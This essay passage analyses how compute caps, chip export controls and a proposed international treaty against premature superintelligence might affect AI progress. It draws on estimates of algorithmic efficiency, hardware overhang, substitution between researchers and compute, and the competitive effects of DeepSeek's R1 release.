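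Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended these trends to the compute levels of 2023 and attributed 88% of the gain, counted in doublings, to the Transformer and to a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

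On this evidence, a cap would allow many discoveries but take away most of their benefit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the point with two simple models of capability, C, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

$$C = A \cdot T \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

Suppose a cap holds T at 100 while A improves from 50 to 100 and then to 200. In the first model, capability rises from 5,000 to 10,000 and then to 20,000. In the second model, which is deliberately extreme, capability stops at 10,000 because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms.

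Cunningham and colleagues also offer the best reply on behalf of critics of caps. Developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because their compute kept growing. Under a long-lasting limit, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists other possible ways around a shortage, such as using small experiments to predict more accurately how a large model will behave. Data from the past decade can't test these ideas, because compute grew throughout that period.

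Even if they are right, the cap would mainly redirect research. It would speed up overall progress only if methods for small runs improved faster than large-run methods and compute combined would have improved without it. Barnett and Sanderson and colleagues claim only that progress would continue.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

How much a cap slows research also depends on how well researchers can make up for lost experiments by designing the remaining ones better or choosing them more carefully. The elasticity of substitution between research staff and compute measures this. Suppose the two matter equally, and a laboratory doubles its staff while a cap halves its compute. Its research output rises by about 15% if the elasticity is 2.58 and falls by half if the elasticity is zero.

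Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, obtained both of these elasticities from the same data, which cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years from 2014 to 2024. Their basic equation is

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where K is research compute, L is staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate came out at 2.58. This makes compute and researchers look like close substitutes.

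The second version of the model counts experiments instead of operations, and assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the leading models. If an operation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a frontier-sized experiment becomes ten times more expensive. The companies spent a falling share of their budgets on wages as these experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

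Neither figure is reliable. The study had only 27 observations, its staff numbers included people who did no research, and it estimated many wages from job advertisements and similar sources. No company published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for that year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs only 10%.

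The assumption is a particular problem for the second version. It fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, which is one of the things the model is supposed to explain. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which can by itself produce an elasticity near zero.

Other work has not settled how large the elasticity is. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an earlier essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate. It also calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold before compute prevented further gains. Extra research labour can therefore speed up progress a lot even when labour and compute are complements.

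In the online discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a commenter argued that researchers and compute are unlikely to be strong complements, since the ratio between them has changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit. The respondent accepted this for compute in general but found it less convincing for frontier-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on the same point. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements but leaves the role of experimental compute to future work.

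Experiments inside AI companies could provide a better answer. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the two are complements.

AI systems now do some of the research, and they run on chips, so a cap on all compute would limit part of the research workforce as well as its experiments. But more AI labour may not help much. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt.

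### Hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. As soon as the ban ended, developers could train much larger models on chips that had improved during the ban.

The size of the overhang would depend on what the cap covers. A reader commenting on the forum post *Against argument from overhang risk* estimates that after a three-year pause, the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. That looks far too high. Barnett cites growth of about 1.3-fold a year in compute per dollar, which comes to only 2.2-fold over three years.

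The number of chips could matter more than their price. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 36-fold over three years. A pause that banned only large training runs might not slow this growth much, because companies also need chips to run existing models. A cap on hardware would leave far fewer chips available when the rule ended.

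AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had jumped ahead after a pause and found no good examples. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, readers raised two partial cases, land speed records and the US navy between the world wars, but the author did not think either changed the conclusion much. One reader raised a more serious objection. Most technologies stall during a pause because research on them stops, but AI may depend more on compute, which other industries would keep making cheaper. The historical search is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

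Progress can also speed up after a pause without total progress exceeding what it would have been with no pause. Suppose capabilities normally improve by 10 points a year and a pause stops them for three years. By the end of the fourth year, developers who never paused would have gained 40 points, while paused developers who resumed at the old rate would have gained 10. To catch up completely, the paused developers would have to gain 40 points in that one year, four times the normal rate.

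*Cruxes for overhang*, another forum post, puts the likely outcome between these two. Overhang alone can therefore make progress more sudden, which matters for safety, but it can't put the world ahead of where it would have been without the pause. To do that, the pause would also have to produce additional algorithms that still worked in much larger models. Governments could make the jump smaller by raising the cap in steps.

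### A treaty that limits research too

Barnett is also one of four MIRI researchers behind a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress towards AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The main limits are:

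- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.
- Researchers may not work on more capable general AI, or on anything that would make the treaty harder to verify.

Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore exceed the lower threshold easily but would struggle to exceed the upper one.

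Scher and colleagues propose the research ban because they expect better algorithms to weaken the other limits. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² FLOP, which requires no approval, what now takes 10²⁴. Eventually an ordinary home computer might be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or two years' worth of progress. A completely different approach to AI might need little compute from the start.

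The threefold rate comes from years in which compute was growing quickly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gains depended on that growth, better algorithms would weaken a cap more slowly than the treaty's drafters fear. But even if algorithmic efficiency doubled half as often, the gains would close the gap between the two thresholds in under nine years, and the drafters want a halt that could last for decades.

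Enforcing the research ban would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They cite limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents, but say they are "not excited" about restricting science. If the ban worked, it would remove the first way a cap can backfire, because it would stop researchers from responding to the cap by developing better algorithms.

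### Pauses and legal thresholds so far

No worldwide cap exists, and the rules now in force are much weaker. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows developers to train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but places extra duties on them. A small developer might stay below that threshold to avoid the duties, and so work more on efficiency. For a leading developer, the duties are probably far less of a burden than giving up the extra compute. Josephson points out that better algorithms allow significant gains below any threshold, which makes it hard to know where to set one.

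OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, but those pauses are a poor test of what a cap would do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case for redirected research that depends on a long-term limit. A company that expects to resume training soon has little reason to change its research plans, and it can still use its chips for other experiments.

Outsiders would also struggle to detect a shift in effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that little information is available on the compute used to train models since 2024. Research was also changing quickly for other reasons. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless the companies publish much more about how they use their compute, outsiders cannot separate the effect of a pause from changes like this one.

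## Adding up the effect on the world's most advanced systems

A cap reduces the compute available to frontier developers, while a control on one country might give them better methods. Forecasters usually combine these effects by multiplying growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. A developer with five times as much compute as last year, and methods that need a third of the compute for the same result, can train as if its compute had grown 15-fold. The same arithmetic can roughly show how a restriction affects the frontier, but it depends on the restricted country's share of useful research. Nobody has measured that share, so the calculation below is an illustration rather than an estimate.

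### A gain of nine days a year

Suppose the frontier's compute grows fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, for a combined fifteenfold increase. Suppose also that the restricted country supplies 15% of the efficiency gains that frontier developers can use, and that a restriction raises that country's output by 41%, the same percentage by which the 2007 US rule raised Chinese importers' patent applications.

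Growth rates multiply, so it is easier to work in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and count every doubling equally. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. The extra research raises it by 15% of 41%, or about 6%, to 1.17, which means that efficiency grows 3.21 times a year instead of 3. Total progress rises from 15 times to about 16. In logarithms that is 2.5% faster, so the frontier would cover a normal year's progress in 356 days, nine days early. In general,

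$$\text{gain} = \frac{s\,r\,\ln a}{\ln c + \ln a}$$

where s is the restricted country's share, r is its response, a is the yearly growth in efficiency and c is the yearly growth in compute.

The gain vanishes if the frontier's compute grows 4.7 times a year instead of 5. An export control need not reduce the frontier's compute, but a cap on all developers would. If a cap halved compute growth to 2.5 times a year, efficiency would have to grow 6 times a year to keep total progress at 15 times a year. Even if every developer in the world responded as strongly as the Chinese importers did, efficiency would grow only 4.7 times, and total progress would fall to just under 12 times.

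That probably overstates progress under the cap, because efficiency gains also depend on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and co-authors that pre-training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

### Which number matters most

The starting figure for compute is still reasonable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Broader measures are lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and that about half of the 2025 total served customers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, more investment and better algorithms to get combined growth of roughly 10 times a year, not 15.

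Growth in compute may also slow soon. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The leading laboratories have outpaced that partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that their growth will depend more on total production as that share rises. They have also lengthened their training runs about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, a far bigger change than any in the illustration.

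Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more:

- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, lists three sources that put it at about three to four times a year.
- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only 1.6 when the data and the size of the model stay the same.
- *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses a doubling every 4.5 months, or about six times a year.
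- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16 to 60 times. It measures how quickly later models match an existing level of performance with less compute, which may differ from progress at the frontier itself.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) shows why the range is so wide. The study measured how much Meta's Llama models improved with more compute under the same training recipe, and attributed any industry progress beyond that to better algorithms. Only three generations of Llama had enough data, and they gave estimates of 5, 4 and 20 times for yearly efficiency growth. The central estimate was 6 times, but the study could not rule out anything from 1 to 50.

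The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Input changed | New value | Change in speed of frontier progress | Compute growth at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +2.5% | 4.67 times |
| Efficiency growth | 1.6 times | +1.4% | 4.86 times |
| Efficiency growth | 10 times | +3.6% | 4.34 times |
| Efficiency growth | 60 times | +4.4% | 3.89 times |
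| Compute growth | 2.5 times | +3.4% | 2.34 times |
| Restricted country's share | 5% | +0.8% | 4.89 times |
| Restricted country's share | 30% | +5.0% | 4.37 times |
| Response to the restriction | −9.9% | −0.6% | No gain |

The choice of efficiency growth estimate matters little here, since moving from the lowest to the highest only raises the gain from 1.4% to 4.4%. The innovation response matters most because it can be negative. The −9.9% in the last row is the change in patent applications at Chinese companies on the Entity List.

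Neither patent figure is likely to describe AI laboratories well, because a shortage of chips also limits their experiments.

The restricted country's share of usable efficiency gains is a guess. Barnett recorded the country behind each innovation on his list, such as rotary embeddings, which came from a Chinese company in 2021, before the chip controls. But counting innovations would not measure how much compute each one saved. The share would have to be very large to speed up the frontier much. At a response of 41%, the restricted country would need to supply 60% of all usable efficiency gains to make the frontier 10% faster.

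Better AI also helps with AI research, so a small gain could in principle lead to further gains. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra outside inputs if each one-unit rise in model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, though they think it has been rising. At 9%, a small gain would not cause lasting acceleration.

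### Lost sales and suppliers' research

Controls could slow compute growth at the frontier if chip companies lose money they would have spent on designing better chips. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. If that rate fell to 39% and nothing else changed, the gain in the illustration would disappear.

US suppliers do lose money when their Chinese customers are put on a US control list. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, compared these suppliers with similar US exporters. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than general market movements would explain, a loss of market value of $857 million for the average company and $130 billion for all 156. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. They also dropped Chinese customers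 that were not on any list, and in the following three years they did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

The $130 billion is a fall in what investors expected the companies to earn over many years, not a cut in research budgets. Crosignani and colleagues did not measure R&D, and they found no significant fall in capital spending. Their share-price data end in 2022, so the data mostly cover the period before the AI chip rules.

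CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined R&D spending at 30 leading chip companies. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls increased their R&D spending by 68% over the next two years, compared with 27% for the others. After the 2019 Huawei listing, both groups increased it by about 30%. The report found no sign of harm, but harm after 2022 would have been very hard to detect because, as the report acknowledges, the companies that lost Chinese sales were the ones selling AI chips during an AI boom. Their R&D spending might have grown even faster with the Chinese sales.

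When the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for chips it had designed for China and could not sell elsewhere. Its revenue that quarter was still 69% higher than a year earlier. Most of the suppliers in the New York Fed study did not have comparable demand from other buyers.

Foreign competitors can also pick up sales that American firms lose. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, estimates that US firms would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year of a complete break with China, while firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan, Japan and mainland China would gain a total of about $71 billion. Crosignani and colleagues likewise found that non-US suppliers of the targeted Chinese firms increased their revenue. Some of the research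 money therefore moves to other companies. How much that slows progress at the frontier depends on whether those companies spend it as well as Nvidia would have.

A 2024 commentary from CEPA, another Washington think tank, cited the $130 billion loss and the research that followed the 2007 rule to argue that controls hurt American business while helping Chinese companies. Both findings count against the controls if the goal is national leadership, but the American loss and the Chinese gain partly cancel out in their effect on global progress.

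### Duplicated work and secrecy

The improvement in chips could also slow because Chinese engineers are rebuilding products that already exist. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes Chinese companies developing their own memory chips, central processors and GPUs to replace foreign ones. If those engineers would otherwise have supplied a sixth of the worldwide improvement in AI chips, losing all of their contribution would cancel the illustration's gain. Their share is probably smaller, since American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies lead in all the main parts of an accelerator. If it were 5%, duplication would cancel about three-tenths of the gain.

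Some of the new Chinese work is original. CSIS describes a Peking University transistor made of a new material, which its inventors say runs 40% faster than TSMC's 3-nanometre devices and uses 10% less energy. Beijing previously concentrated on manufacturing but has begun to fund much more chip research. However, the transistor is still far from mass production, and none of this work has yet improved the chips that frontier developers use.

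Secrecy could undo the gain more directly. If a restriction raises Chinese laboratories' output by 41% but makes them withhold 29% of it, frontier developers receive about as much as before, because 1.41 × 0.71 is about 1. The leading Chinese laboratories have kept publishing so far, but Beijing's proposed export licences for AI technologies could change that. American laboratories had become secretive for other reasons. For example, OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training in March 2023, citing competition and safety, when Chinese models were still well behind.

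### Whether rivalry makes the leaders spend more

Even if a strong Chinese rival supplied no methods, it could speed up progress at the frontier if American companies spent more for fear of losing their lead. In the illustration, rivalry that raised the frontier's compute growth from 5 to 5.35 times a year would double the gain. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is the best available test of this effect.

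Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, because investors at first thought DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model might reduce developers' need for chips. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of R1's release, notes that OpenAI cut its prices twice and describes the release of its o3-mini model on 31 January as a response. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and already planned to release it around the end of January, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company would bring some releases forward. The price cuts are more believable as a reaction, but they leave a company with less money for research unless customers buy much more.

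Spending on data centres kept rising. In February 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, said it would invest about $75 billion that year, up from about $53 billion in 2024. The boom was well under way before R1 came out. More than two weeks earlier, on 3 January, Microsoft had announced a plan to spend $80 billion on AI data centres.

The compute figures are also inconclusive. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, which is consistent with a push after DeepSeek. But the estimates are uncertain, and the electrical power of OpenAI's chips roughly tripled in each year. Large data centres also take about two years to build, so companies must have planned much of the 2025 capacity before anyone outside China was worried about DeepSeek.

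Measures of model capabilities show no jump after R1's release. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed, but the change began in about April 2024, nine months before R1. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. A change of 2.5% would be too small to see in either series, so R1 may have had a small effect on the leading systems, but not a large one.

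Even a large effect would count in favour of restrictions only if the restrictions had made DeepSeek a stronger rival. Liang called the chip ban his company's main problem, and with more chips, DeepSeek would probably have put more pressure on OpenAI.

Restrictions on the models themselves would weaken that pressure further. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that excluding Chinese models from Western markets would reduce competition for domestic suppliers and deny Western firms cheap models. In July 2026 a coalition of US technology companies made the same points in an open letter. Most American AI labs signed it, although a ban would have removed some of their competitors.
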